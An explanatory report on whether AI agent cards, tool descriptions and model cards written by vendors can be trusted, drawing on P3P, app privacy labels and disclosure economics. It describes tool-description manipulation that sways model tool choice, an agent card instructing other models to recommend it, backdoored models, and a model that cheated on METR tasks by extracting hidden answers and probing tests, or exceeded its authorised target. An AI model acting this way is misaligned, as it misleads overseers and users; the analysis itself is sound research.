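The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), published as a web standard in 2002, was an early attempt to make websites describe themselves to software. A site could summarise its use of cookies in a string of short codes called a compact policy. Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 read these codes and, by default, rejected third-party cookies that came without them. This gave websites a strong reason to send codes but much less reason to make them accurate.

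Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 sites and found errors in 11,176 of them (34%). Their software checked for nonexistent codes, missing required codes, and contradictory codes. Some errors were typos, but the researchers attribute most to sites trying to avoid cookie blocking. Amazon's policy consisted of the meaningless code "AMZN", and in 2009 Facebook's was "HONK".

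About 98% of the faulty policies got their cookies through because Internet Explorer blocked only certain combinations of valid codes and ignored codes it didn't recognise. Internet Explorer also treated a page shown inside a frame as a third party, even when both pages came from the same server. Microsoft's support site recommended an incomplete policy as a workaround, and Leon and colleagues found 2,756 copies of it. Under P3P, leaving out a code counted as denying the practice it described, so a site that listed no categories of data was in effect claiming to collect none.

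A valid policy could also be false. A blog post on the publisher O'Reilly's site recommended a string of codes that would get past any privacy setting. The string contained none of the errors that the software could detect, and 4,360 sites used it. Leon and colleagues examined 30 of those sites by hand. They couldn't find a privacy policy in ordinary language on 15, and none of the policies on the other 15 properly matched the codes. The real error rate was therefore higher than the 34% that the software detected.

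Site operators risked little by sending a false P3P policy. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that consumers could rely on a P3P policy as a legally binding statement, but eight years later the US Federal Trade Commission had not taken action over any deceptive machine-readable policy.

### Apple's privacy labels

Apple introduced app privacy labels in December 2020. Developers choose from 32 kinds of data and six purposes, and the App Store displays their choices. Apple says it hasn't verified the information. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) ran 5,102 iPhone apps and compared the data they sent with their labels.

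Researchers found that 3,423 of the App Store apps they studied (67%) had labels that didn't match their behaviour. Of those, 3,281 failed to disclose some data and its purposes, and 1,628 gave the wrong purpose. The 67% isn't a rate for the whole App Store, because the researchers favoured apps that used sensitive functions or whose labels contradicted their privacy policies.

Other studies used different methods and also found problems. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites an analysis of 1,759 apps in which 80% of those claiming to collect no data contained at least one tracking library. An app can contain such a library without using it, so some of those labels may have been true. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) cites a comparison of labels with written privacy policies. Among the apps that had both, 88.0% showed a possible discrepancy, but comparing two statements by the same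 developer can't show which one is wrong.

Many developers probably didn't know what their apps were doing. Apps often include code from advertising and analytics companies, and Apple holds the developer responsible for disclosing what that code collects. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 of the guides that such companies wrote to help developers fill in the privacy label, and found that 14 were incomplete, wrong or vague. For example, code from the analytics firm Flurry collected precise locations in 76 apps, but Flurry's guide didn't list location as data to declare, so a developer who followed it would have published a false label.

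Developers also had a reason to leave things out of their labels. *Honesty is the Best Policy* cites evidence that declaring sensitive data reduces demand for an app. It also describes a study that found likely under-reporting by developers who needed a label, accurate or not, before they could update their apps.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Vendors write their own agent cards and tool descriptions, and neither A2A nor MCP checks them against the software. A favourable description can win an agent work. If an MCP client automatically approved tools marked as read-only, tool authors would have much the same incentive that Internet Explorer gave websites, because even a false mark would spare their users approval requests.

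AI developers also depend on components they don't fully understand. The invoice vendor didn't train the base model and may never have read the code of its PDF converter. If the converter's author fails to mention an upload, the vendor is in the same position as the developers who relied on Flurry.

A tool description that gets the tool's inputs wrong can make a call fail, and the author may hear about it, whereas a false privacy label doesn't make an app crash. Such failures should gradually lead authors to correct errors about how to use a tool. They won't expose errors about what else the tool does, because an invoice search that also secretly sends data elsewhere still returns the right invoices.

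Another difference is that language models can now compare free text with code with little human work. Leon and colleagues could check only the form of most P3P policies because comparing them with written policies took too much human work. DCIChecker can compare the descriptions of thousands of open-source tools with their code, so a registry could realistically check tools before listing them. Closed agents remain closer to P3P because outsiders can read their descriptions but can't see most of what they do.

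The history suggests that a claim deserves the most suspicion when it automatically benefits whoever makes it and nobody checks it. By that standard, a false `readOnlyHint` is a greater worry than a wrong parameter type.

### Can a language model write the description?

A language model can fill in more of a model card than most developers do, but its answers can only be as good as its sources. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents CardGen, a system that answers 31 questions about a model. It answers each one from relevant passages it finds in the model's research paper and code documentation. Human annotators compared the results for 50 models with cards written by people. Selected scores are below (higher is better).

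| Measure | Human | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.99 | 5.24 |
| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 6.04 | 4.51 |
| Understandability | 2.49 | 7.11 | 6.21 | 4.99 |

The scores are probably average ranks, because those for the human cards and the seven language models add up to 36 on every measure, as they would if annotators had ranked eight cards from 1 to 8. If so, a high score means only that a card was better than the others. The human cards ranked first for accuracy, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was small enough to be due to chance. They ranked last or next to last for completeness and understandability. Hugging Face staff had written them to be concise, which probably lowered their completeness scores.

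MetaGAI, the 2026 benchmark of machine-written cards, used newer models and gave them only the research paper. The best performer, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.55 out of 5 for the quality of its model cards but left out 21% of the fields in the reference cards. Its results barely improved when Zhang and colleagues also gave it the code documentation and Hugging Face page, so the model seems to have overlooked information already in the paper.

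The models did best where the paper contained plenty of detail. On average, they filled more than 70% of the fields on model details and performance, but fewer than half of those on ethical considerations and maintenance. In an extreme case, GPT-5-Mini scored 4.28 for quality but filled only 22% of the model card fields, so a reader who judged its cards by the quality of the writing could easily overlook how much was missing.

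These scores call for some caution because language models wrote the reference cards and judged the answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had also selected the evidence for the reference cards, which may have given it an advantage. Human annotators rated samples of the reference cards, but the correct answers did not come from human experts on each model.

An accurate summary can also repeat false claims from its source. Liu, Li and colleagues warn that papers may overstate what a model can do and that a generated card may copy the claim. A language model also cannot report the result of a test that nobody ran. If the invoice vendor never tested its agent with hidden instructions, the only accurate entry for that test in a generated card is `not_tested`.

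Software is better suited to keeping facts up to date. When the vendor changed its base model in June, an ordinary script could have copied the new identifier from the product's settings into the header. A language model could draft a tool's description from its current code each time the author releases a new version. The author would still need to check the draft, preferably with software that tests both whether the code does what the description says and whether the description covers what the code does.

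### Can a model describe itself?

The finance manager could ask the invoice agent what it does instead of reading a model's documentation. Much of the answer might repeat the vendor's instructions or text from the model's training data. Researchers have studied whether models can report anything about themselves that they didn't learn from a description.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained language models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky financial choices or writing insecure code, without naming the behaviour. Many of the models could then describe it, and one trained on insecure code reported that its code was insecure. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), which cites the experiment, calls this ability "behavioral self-awareness".

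The same study tested models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The models could sometimes recognise that they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't state the trigger. For a safety check, knowing that a backdoor may exist is more useful than knowing its trigger. A buyer who learns that the invoice agent may have one could decide not to use it, even if they couldn't tell which invoices would set it off.

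Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model has information about itself that an outside observer doesn't. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions. The models predicted these properties better than other models trained on the same data did. Their confidence also matched how often they were right, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. The last result matters for documentation because a written card doesn't update itself when a developer retrains the model.

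This is good evidence for some self-knowledge, but it doesn't show that self-reports are reliable enough to publish. The models had special training for the task, and Binder and colleagues leave more complex situations to future work. Predicting an answer is also different from detecting whether it is correct. A model could correctly predict that it will read the date on an invoice as 3 April, yet fail to detect that the intended date is 4 March.

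To test whether an agent can predict its own error rate, the vendor would need invoices with known due dates, which it could also use to measure the error rate directly. Self-predictions would be more useful for unusual invoices outside the test set, where the agent could ask a person to check a doubtful date. The vendor would still have to test whether the agent makes more mistakes when its confidence is low.

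A model's self-knowledge also doesn't cover the rest of the configuration. The invoice agent's only information about its PDF converter is the tool's description. If that description lists the conversion as local, and the finance manager asks whether her invoices ever leave the firm's computers, the agent may reason correctly from the description and answer no, even though the converter uploads every file.

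## When is a description written by an interested party credible?

A description from an interested party is credible if readers can check it, if its author wants the same result as the reader, or if the author would lose more than they gain by lying. Safety claims on agent cards and in tool descriptions usually meet none of these conditions. Vendors also make innocent errors, but this section is about what they gain from a false claim and why a reader might believe it.

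### Cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that a speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener can't check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. In the model, the sender in effect reports only which range the truth falls in. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the less the receiver can learn.

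Suppose invoice agents' reliability scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A finance manager who knew an agent's score would give it that percentage of her invoices. The vendor wants the agent to get 10 percentage points more, but not every invoice, because failures bring support costs. If the manager believed the exact scores vendors reported, the vendor of an agent that scores 50 would report 60, so she soon stops believing those reports.

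A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose vendors report only "below 30" or "above 30", and she responds with the average of the reported range, 15% or 65% of her invoices. A vendor whose agent scores exactly 30 would like 40%, which is equally far from both. Vendors with lower scores prefer 15% and those with higher scores prefer 65%, so nobody gains by lying. If vendors wanted only 2 points more than she did, they could credibly report up to five ranges. If they wanted 25 points more, she could learn nothing from any message.

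MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) covers the two extremes. If the sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything and the receiver can believe it. If their interests are directly opposed, the message gives the receiver no information.

One agent card can contain claims of both kinds. The vendor and the caller both want the connection to work, so the vendor has no reason to lie about the agent's address or input types. But most vendors want the sale whether or not their agent is safe. If they can write "safe" without risk or effort, they will all do so, and the finance manager should then ignore the word.

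### What a declaration of safety is worth

A statement is evidence of safety only if safe agents are more likely to come with it than unsafe ones. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

odds of unsafe after the statement = odds of unsafe before × (share of unsafe agents with the statement ÷ share of safe agents with it)

Suppose 5% of 2,000 agents are unsafe, and all 2,000 vendors declare their agents safe. An agent declared safe still has a 5% chance of being unsafe, because safe and unsafe agents carry the same declaration. Now suppose an independent test passes 95% of safe agents and 10% of unsafe ones. It would pass 1,805 safe agents and 10 unsafe ones, so an agent that passes has about a 0.6% chance of being unsafe.

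| Group | Safe agents | Unsafe agents | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 1,900 | 100 | 5% |
| Declared safe by the vendor | 1,900 | 100 | 5% |
| Passed the test | 1,805 | 10 | 0.55% |
| Failed the test | 95 | 90 | 49% |

The test cuts the buyer's risk to about a ninth, even though just over half of the agents it rejects are safe. Its value depends on unsafe agents continuing to fail. If vendors learned the questions in advance and half of the unsafe agents passed, the risk among agents that pass would rise to 2.7%. If vendors could write "passed" on their cards without anyone checking, the risk would return to 5%.

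### Unravelling: when silence is bad news

When sellers can stay silent but can't lie, under certain conditions they will reveal even unfavourable facts without any law requiring it. Grossman (1981) showed this in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, as did Milgrom (1981) in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose vendors have test scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and a buyer can verify any score that a vendor publishes. If nobody published, she would assume an average of 3, so vendors with a 4 or 5 would publish. The average among the remaining vendors is now 2, so those with a 3 publish as well. That leaves an average of 1.5, so those with a 2 also publish. Only vendors with a 1 have nothing to gain from publishing, and the buyer can correctly infer that any vendor who doesn't publish has the worst score. Economists call this process unravelling.

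Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the theory on 324 people in a laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high.

Senders who had a 4 or 5 reported it more than 90% of the time, but those with a 2 reported it only 44.5% of the time, and those with a 1 only 11.0%. Hiding a 2 was the right choice, because receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.3 on average when the sender was silent. These receivers overestimated how often silent senders were hiding a 2 or 3.

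Full unravelling eventually occurred in only one version of the experiment, in which players switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Switching roles without this feedback made little difference, and showing players overall disclosure rates near the end was not enough either. An article on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

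Receivers in the experiment had an easier task than readers of AI documentation, because they knew that the sender had the number and had chosen to hide it. The finance manager often knows neither of these things, and most of the theory's other assumptions don't hold for her either.

| Assumption | AI documentation |
|---|---|
| Sellers can't make false claims | Anyone can write a false sentence on an agent card |
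| The seller has the information | The vendor may never have run the test |
| The buyer notices missing information | An A2A card has no safety field, so there is no blank to notice |
| The buyer reads silence as bad news | Many people are too generous, unless they get repeated feedback |
| Disclosure costs little | Publishing a result is cheap, but producing one may not be |
| The buyer can take in every fact | A model card may report dozens of scores |

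Vendors may avoid testing on purpose. Jin and colleagues cite theoretical work in which sellers choose not to learn their product's quality so that nobody can demand the information. They also cite a model in which a seller withholds good news because disclosing it would lead customers to expect an update every time. An AI vendor that releases a new version each month could easily have the same worry.

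Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. This suggests that if a model card lists 10 benchmark scores out of a possible 40, and the tests are comparable, the lowest listed score is a reasonable upper limit for each of the other 30.

The firm's purchasing program could be stricter than the people in the experiment and treat every missing safety result as a failure. But vendors had published internal safety results for only 5 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, so this rule would currently reject most of the market, including some good products. One firm's rule also gives vendors little reason to publish. Unravelling happens only if enough buyers penalise silence to make disclosure worthwhile.

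### Changing a tool's description but not the tool

The language models tested in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) were swayed by praise that any vendor could easily add, which a reader who understood cheap talk would ignore. The researchers took requests from a standard test of tool use, each with one suitable tool. They added a copy of that tool with the same inputs and an edited description, then recorded how often the model used each version correctly.

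When both descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the one listed second in 13.6%. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every request in both orders, which gave 516 cases for each edit. The table shows the ratio of the models' uses of the edited version to their uses of the original.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
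| Says the tool is the best one and should have priority | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Says someone actively maintains the tool | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Says a well-known AI company trusts it | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Says it has 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Adds an example of how to use it | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Makes the description longer | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| All six together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The paper's more than tenfold advantage compares the edited tool's use with its rival's, not with its own use before the edits. If the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 would use each copy correctly in about 47% of cases, averaged over both positions. With all six edits, the edited copy rose to 75.6% and the original fell to 6.2%. The edits increased the tool's use by about 60%, mostly by diverting use from the original. In a market with many similar tools, honest vendors would bear most of the loss.

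Across ten models, a tool whose description simply claimed that it was the best and deserved priority beat the original by 81.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini was the most susceptible, so reasoning at length before answering evidently didn't make it more sceptical. It used the tool with this claim correctly in 87.2% of cases and never used the original correctly.

The two tools in the experiment were identical, so the results can't show whether the same wording would lead a model to choose a worse tool over a better one. Most of the models were small, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may discount such claims.

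Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording would be enough, because a tool's description need not match what the tool does. They suggest giving models a record of each tool's past behaviour, collected from other agents by a trusted third party or a shared protocol. This would replace unverified claims with a form of reputation, provided that vendors couldn't fill the record with fake reports.

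### What annotators found on 310 agent cards

Few vendors seem to have tried this kind of manipulation on public agent cards so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues crawled 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards. Two annotators independently labelled each card using only its text. They agreed on 300 cards and settled the other 10 through discussion, labelling 282 benign, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious in total.

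The malicious card belonged to an agent for analysing cryptocurrency. Among ordinary advertising, its description included an instruction for other models to recommend the agent first in its field. This goes beyond boasting because it is meant to make the decision for the reader. Someone skimming the page would find it unremarkable.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort possible manipulations into three groups. The first is meant to influence which agent a model selects or how an automated checker rates the card. The second misrepresents what the agent does, for example by listing skills that look harmless separately but are dangerous in combination. The third hides the problem, perhaps with lookalike characters, large amounts of irrelevant text or missing information.

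The label "benign" applies to the card, not the agent behind it. A vendor whose agent secretly copies invoices could describe it in modest, ordinary language, and both annotators would have labeled the card benign. The count shows that visibly manipulative text was uncommon, but we can't use it to estimate how many vendors lied.

### Why a good automated judge can be wrong 98% of the time

The same researchers tested whether a language model could screen cards before an orchestrator reads them. They ran the model separately, without tools or memory, so that any hidden instruction it followed could do little damage. They compared nine models' classifications with the human labels, counting suspicious and malicious cards together as "untrusted". GPT-5.5 agreed most closely with the annotators. It caught 25 of the 28 untrusted cards (89.3%) and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones (5.0%).

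Of the 39 cards the judge flagged, 25 were untrusted, a precision of 64%. That figure depends on the share of untrusted cards in the sample, which was 9%. If only one card in 1,000 were untrusted, a set of 100,000 cards would contain 100 untrusted and 99,900 benign ones. The same judge would flag about 89 of the untrusted cards and about 4,995 of the benign ones, so its precision would fall to about 1.8%.

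| Judge | Untrusted cards caught | Benign cards flagged | Precision in the sample | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 64.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 92.0% | about 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 17.8% | 0.2% |

The rate of one in 1,000 is invented but plausible for outright attacks, since the study of agent skills in the previous section confirmed that 0.16% of them were malicious. The sample is also too small for precise estimates. Gemini's low rate of false alarms is based on only two cards. Because the sample contains only one malicious card, the 89.3% mostly measures how well GPT-5.5 spots suspicious advertising.

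The researchers created more attacks artificially by altering 60 real benign cards in ten ways each. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the altered cards and flagged one of the 60 originals. On another 260 cards written by a language model, the nine judges' detection rates ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%. A firm that swaps its judge for a cheaper model could therefore lose most of its protection.

The judge can still be useful at a precision of 1.8% if false alarms do little harm. The finance manager's assistant has three agents to choose from and can easily skip a flagged one. Only about one in 9,000 of the cards it keeps would be untrusted. A public registry that reviewed every flagged card by hand would have to read about 5,000 cards to find 89, and one that removed them automatically would exclude one honest vendor in 20.

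A judge that reads only the card cannot detect a well-written lie. Asking it to look harder for manipulation mainly helps it catch careless authors, and a digital signature would identify who wrote the card without verifying its claims. If nobody can examine the agent itself, the remaining reason to believe a vendor is that it would suffer for lying.

### Reputation

A vendor with a valuable name may tell the truth to protect it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, note that economists have long seen reputations and brand names as ways to make sellers keep their promises without a court or other outside enforcer, because a seller that breaks its word risks losing future sales.

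Suppose a false claim would bring the invoice vendor €50,000 in extra profit, and exposure would cost it €400,000 in future profit. Lying then pays only if the chance of exposure is below 12.5%. A vendor that falsely claims to read due dates accurately would probably be caught, because customers who get reminders too early will complain. If it falsely claims to delete invoices after a week, the chance of exposure could easily be much lower.

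Reputation works best for established companies and for faults that customers notice and talk about. It does little to restrain someone who can cheaply register a new domain after each scandal. It also doesn't help honest newcomers, who may have an excellent product but no record to prove it. A company's good reputation can also mislead people if an attacker takes over its website and replaces its agent card.

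### Repeated dealing

Repeated dealing relies on the buyer's own experience, so it can work even if nobody else has heard of the vendor. The finance manager could give the agent 20 small invoices, check every reminder, and send more work only if the results are good. A vendor that hopes for years of monthly fees has a reason to describe the agent accurately, because disappointed customers can leave. The manager would also get the prompt, repeated feedback that helped people in the disclosure experiment become more sceptical.

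Experience is a good check on the tone of the emails, missed due dates and other frequent, visible faults, but it is much weaker for rare events. If the agent handles 300 invoices without revealing any account details, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Even that limit assumes future invoices will resemble past ones, and a criminal would design an invoice to be different. She would also learn little from experience about secret copying, however long the contract lasts.

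### Liability

Liability makes a false claim expensive even if the vendor doesn't care about future sales. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and verifiable disclosure, where lying is impossible, as two ends of a continuum. Legal penalties and contracts can move a claim away from the cheap-talk end.

A warranty can also help a buyer distinguish good products from bad ones. Suppose the invoice vendor promises to pay €10,000 if its agent ever sends a customer's account details to a stranger. If this happens to one buyer in 1,000 each year, the promise costs the vendor an average of €10 per buyer. The same promise would cost a rival whose agent fails one buyer in ten an average of €1,000 per buyer. If each sale earns €300 a year, the rival would lose money by offering the warranty, although it could still claim for free that its agent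 "never discloses account details".

Legal liability makes a vendor's promise more credible only if the promise is specific enough for a court to decide whether the vendor broke it. "Secure" is probably too vague. The buyer also has to discover a leak and trace it to the agent, and the vendor has to be within reach of a court and able to pay. Large companies with written contracts often meet these conditions, but an anonymous author of a free MCP server rarely does. A law that nobody enforces adds little credibility, as the false P3P privacy policies showed.

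Liability can also make vendors say less. Jin and colleagues cite a model in which a drug company stays silent about possible health risks for fear of lawsuits. If the law punishes false statements but doesn't require vendors to say anything, a cautious vendor may delete the useful sentence about account details and keep "friendly and efficient". Penalties for lying therefore work better when the law or a large customer also requires vendors to answer specific questions.

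All three pressures are weakest when an assistant finds an unfamiliar agent and delegates a task to it within seconds. The firm has no history with the vendor and may have no signed contract, and the assistant's model may contain no information about the vendor's reputation. Unless someone supplies that information or limits the choice to vendors under contract, the assistant has to choose based on claims that a vendor could make just as easily if they were false.

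## Can a description say how safe or misusable a system is?

A description can state how one configuration performed in one test, but it can't establish that a system is safe in general or that nobody could misuse it. Even if the invoice agent's card, its tool descriptions and its base model's card were all complete and true, the finance manager wouldn't know whether the agent is safe for her firm, because that depends partly on who uses it, what else it is connected to, and what has changed since the vendor wrote the description.

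### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at a model alone. One of their examples is a phishing email, which may only mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. A developer could reliably stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, which would also block marketing and ordinary office mail.

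They make a similar argument about disinformation. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore use even a model that never wrote a false sentence, by asking it for accurate summaries of news stories and adding the misleading context afterwards.

*The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003), an April Fools' internet standard published as RFC 3514, required attackers to declare hostile intent in a machine-readable field called the "evil bit". A network scan for harmless research would carry a 0, and the same scan before an attack would carry a 1.

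Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and hidden instructions. They also accept some exceptions. For example, they think it is important to train models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, because that material is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. He thinks deciding where each one belongs takes careful judgement, and that blanket statements against either placement are unhelpful.

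The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because they mostly answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what to examine to find out whether something is safe, while O'Keefe asks where to put a safeguard. A child-resistant cap makes a bottle of pills safer, even though the bottle alone can't show whether a child will be harmed. Similarly, training a model to refuse certain requests can be worthwhile even if a list of its refusals doesn't show that it is safe.

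They still seem to disagree about how often a safeguard inside the model is worthwhile. A footnote by Narayanan and Kapoor suggests a good way to decide. They had listed non-consensual intimate imagery as another exception, but withdrew it because a model can't know whether the person pictured consented. They still think refusing to generate any nudes is worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. On this reasoning, a safeguard in the model makes sense if the request itself reveals the harm, or if blocking harmless requests too would do little damage compared with the harm it prevents.

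### Two test cases

Suppose a criminal buys the invoice agent, loads 500 fake invoices, and has it send polite reminders to companies that owe nothing. Some companies will pay. Each reminder could be identical to a genuine one, so no amount of training would let the language model distinguish the two by their text. Narayanan and Kapoor are clearly right about this case.

The vendor is better placed than the model to catch misuse. It could check that each buyer is a registered business, confirm that the bank account belongs to that business, and investigate when many recipients complain. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that reviewing an account after hundreds of requests is much easier than judging each request as it arrives, because there is more information and an actual attack may reveal the intent. The base model's card would cover none of these measures, since they belong to the vendor's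 service.

Their position is harder to defend for a model with rare hazardous knowledge. They argue that information on creating pathogens is already online, that the difficult steps are practical, such as obtaining materials, and that most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology. But suppose a model contained details of a dangerous procedure that isn't public and that only a few hundred researchers have reason to know. The developer could keep the material out of the training data, or train the model to refuse questions about it, and almost no users would lose anything. O'Keefe's position fits this case better because the danger would fall in nearly every setting.

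This matters most if the developer lets anyone download the model, because the developer then can't monitor how people use their copies or suspend their accounts.

The few hundred researchers would still be worse off. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving sensitive answers only to verified users, because the same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why. Verification supplies some of the missing context, but the service applies this safeguard, so someone running a downloaded copy could leave it out.

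*Position* (2026), a paper on setting hard limits to what models can do, recommends combining controls on the training data, on the model's internal workings, and on its inputs, outputs and actions after release. Each kind fails in its own way when used alone. A description should therefore list the controls that were active during a test. If a model refused 99% of dangerous requests only because a filter in the developer's service blocked them, the figure doesn't show how often a copy without the filter would refuse.

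In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) connect this dispute to an older engineering practice. Traditional safety engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it, so for a self-driving car they consider the road layout, speed limits and weather. McDermid and colleagues call this "downstream" safety. Safety work on the most advanced AI models usually concerns "upstream" dangers that don't depend on a particular use, such as a model evading human control or explaining how to make a bomb. A model card can report tests for upstream dangers, but the finance manager's questions are mostly downstream, and the laboratory that trained the base model doesn't know about her firm.

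### One model, two scores

Even a simple test score depends on more than the model. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came mostly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

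In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are shown here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
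| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is almost as large when both runs use maximum effort. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the one that scored 62.7%.

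Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model performs with features its developer designed. The higher score is usually the relevant one for misuse, because a competent attacker will look for the settings that work best. A buyer needs a result from her own settings, which may match neither harness.

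People can easily leave out the test conditions when they repeat a score. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. If both results had been in records with a harness field, a program could have detected the difference and left the scores unranked.

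The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

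| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. It also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of Sol.

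Safety results have the same weakness. OpenAI's launch page for Astra reports a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. The comparison is informative only if Astra was also tested without those safeguards, but the sentence reporting the results mentions that condition only for Sol. Even a perfect result on this test wouldn't show how Astra behaves with different tools or a different incentive to exceed its target.

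### What a failed attempt shows

A tester who gets a model to do something dangerous has shown that the model can do it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the tester may have used the wrong approach.

Sol's poor results on ARC-AGI-3, for example, were partly due to the test harness. An earlier ARC Prize analysis had given scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that such models could not play the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score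 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding a better score for its own model, but developers have the opposite incentive when they test for dangerous capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor note that if a developer builds the best possible hacking set-up around its model, it might discover that the model is useful for hacking, and would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing such a model. They therefore want outside parties to lead this kind of testing.

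A test can also be too narrow. They criticise an OpenAI study of biological threats because it measured whether a model helped people find information, but not whether it could help them obtain a laboratory, reagents and equipment. A card could truthfully report "little uplift in finding information", which a reader could easily remember as "little uplift".

How much a clean result should reassure a buyer depends on how good the test was at finding the flaw. If *p* is the chance that the flaw exists, *d* is the chance that the test would find it if it did, and the test raises no false alarms, then:

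chance of the flaw after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

Suppose the finance manager thinks there is a 30% chance that the invoice agent can be tricked into revealing account details. If the vendor spent an afternoon trying well-known tricks and had a 50% chance of finding a weakness if one existed (*d* = 0.5), a clean result would lower her estimate only to about 18%. If specialists spent two weeks on it and had a 95% chance, her estimate would fall to about 2%. In either case, the vendor could truthfully write "no leaks found". Nobody knows *d* exactly, and if the model behaves differently when tested, *d* is lower than the testers think.

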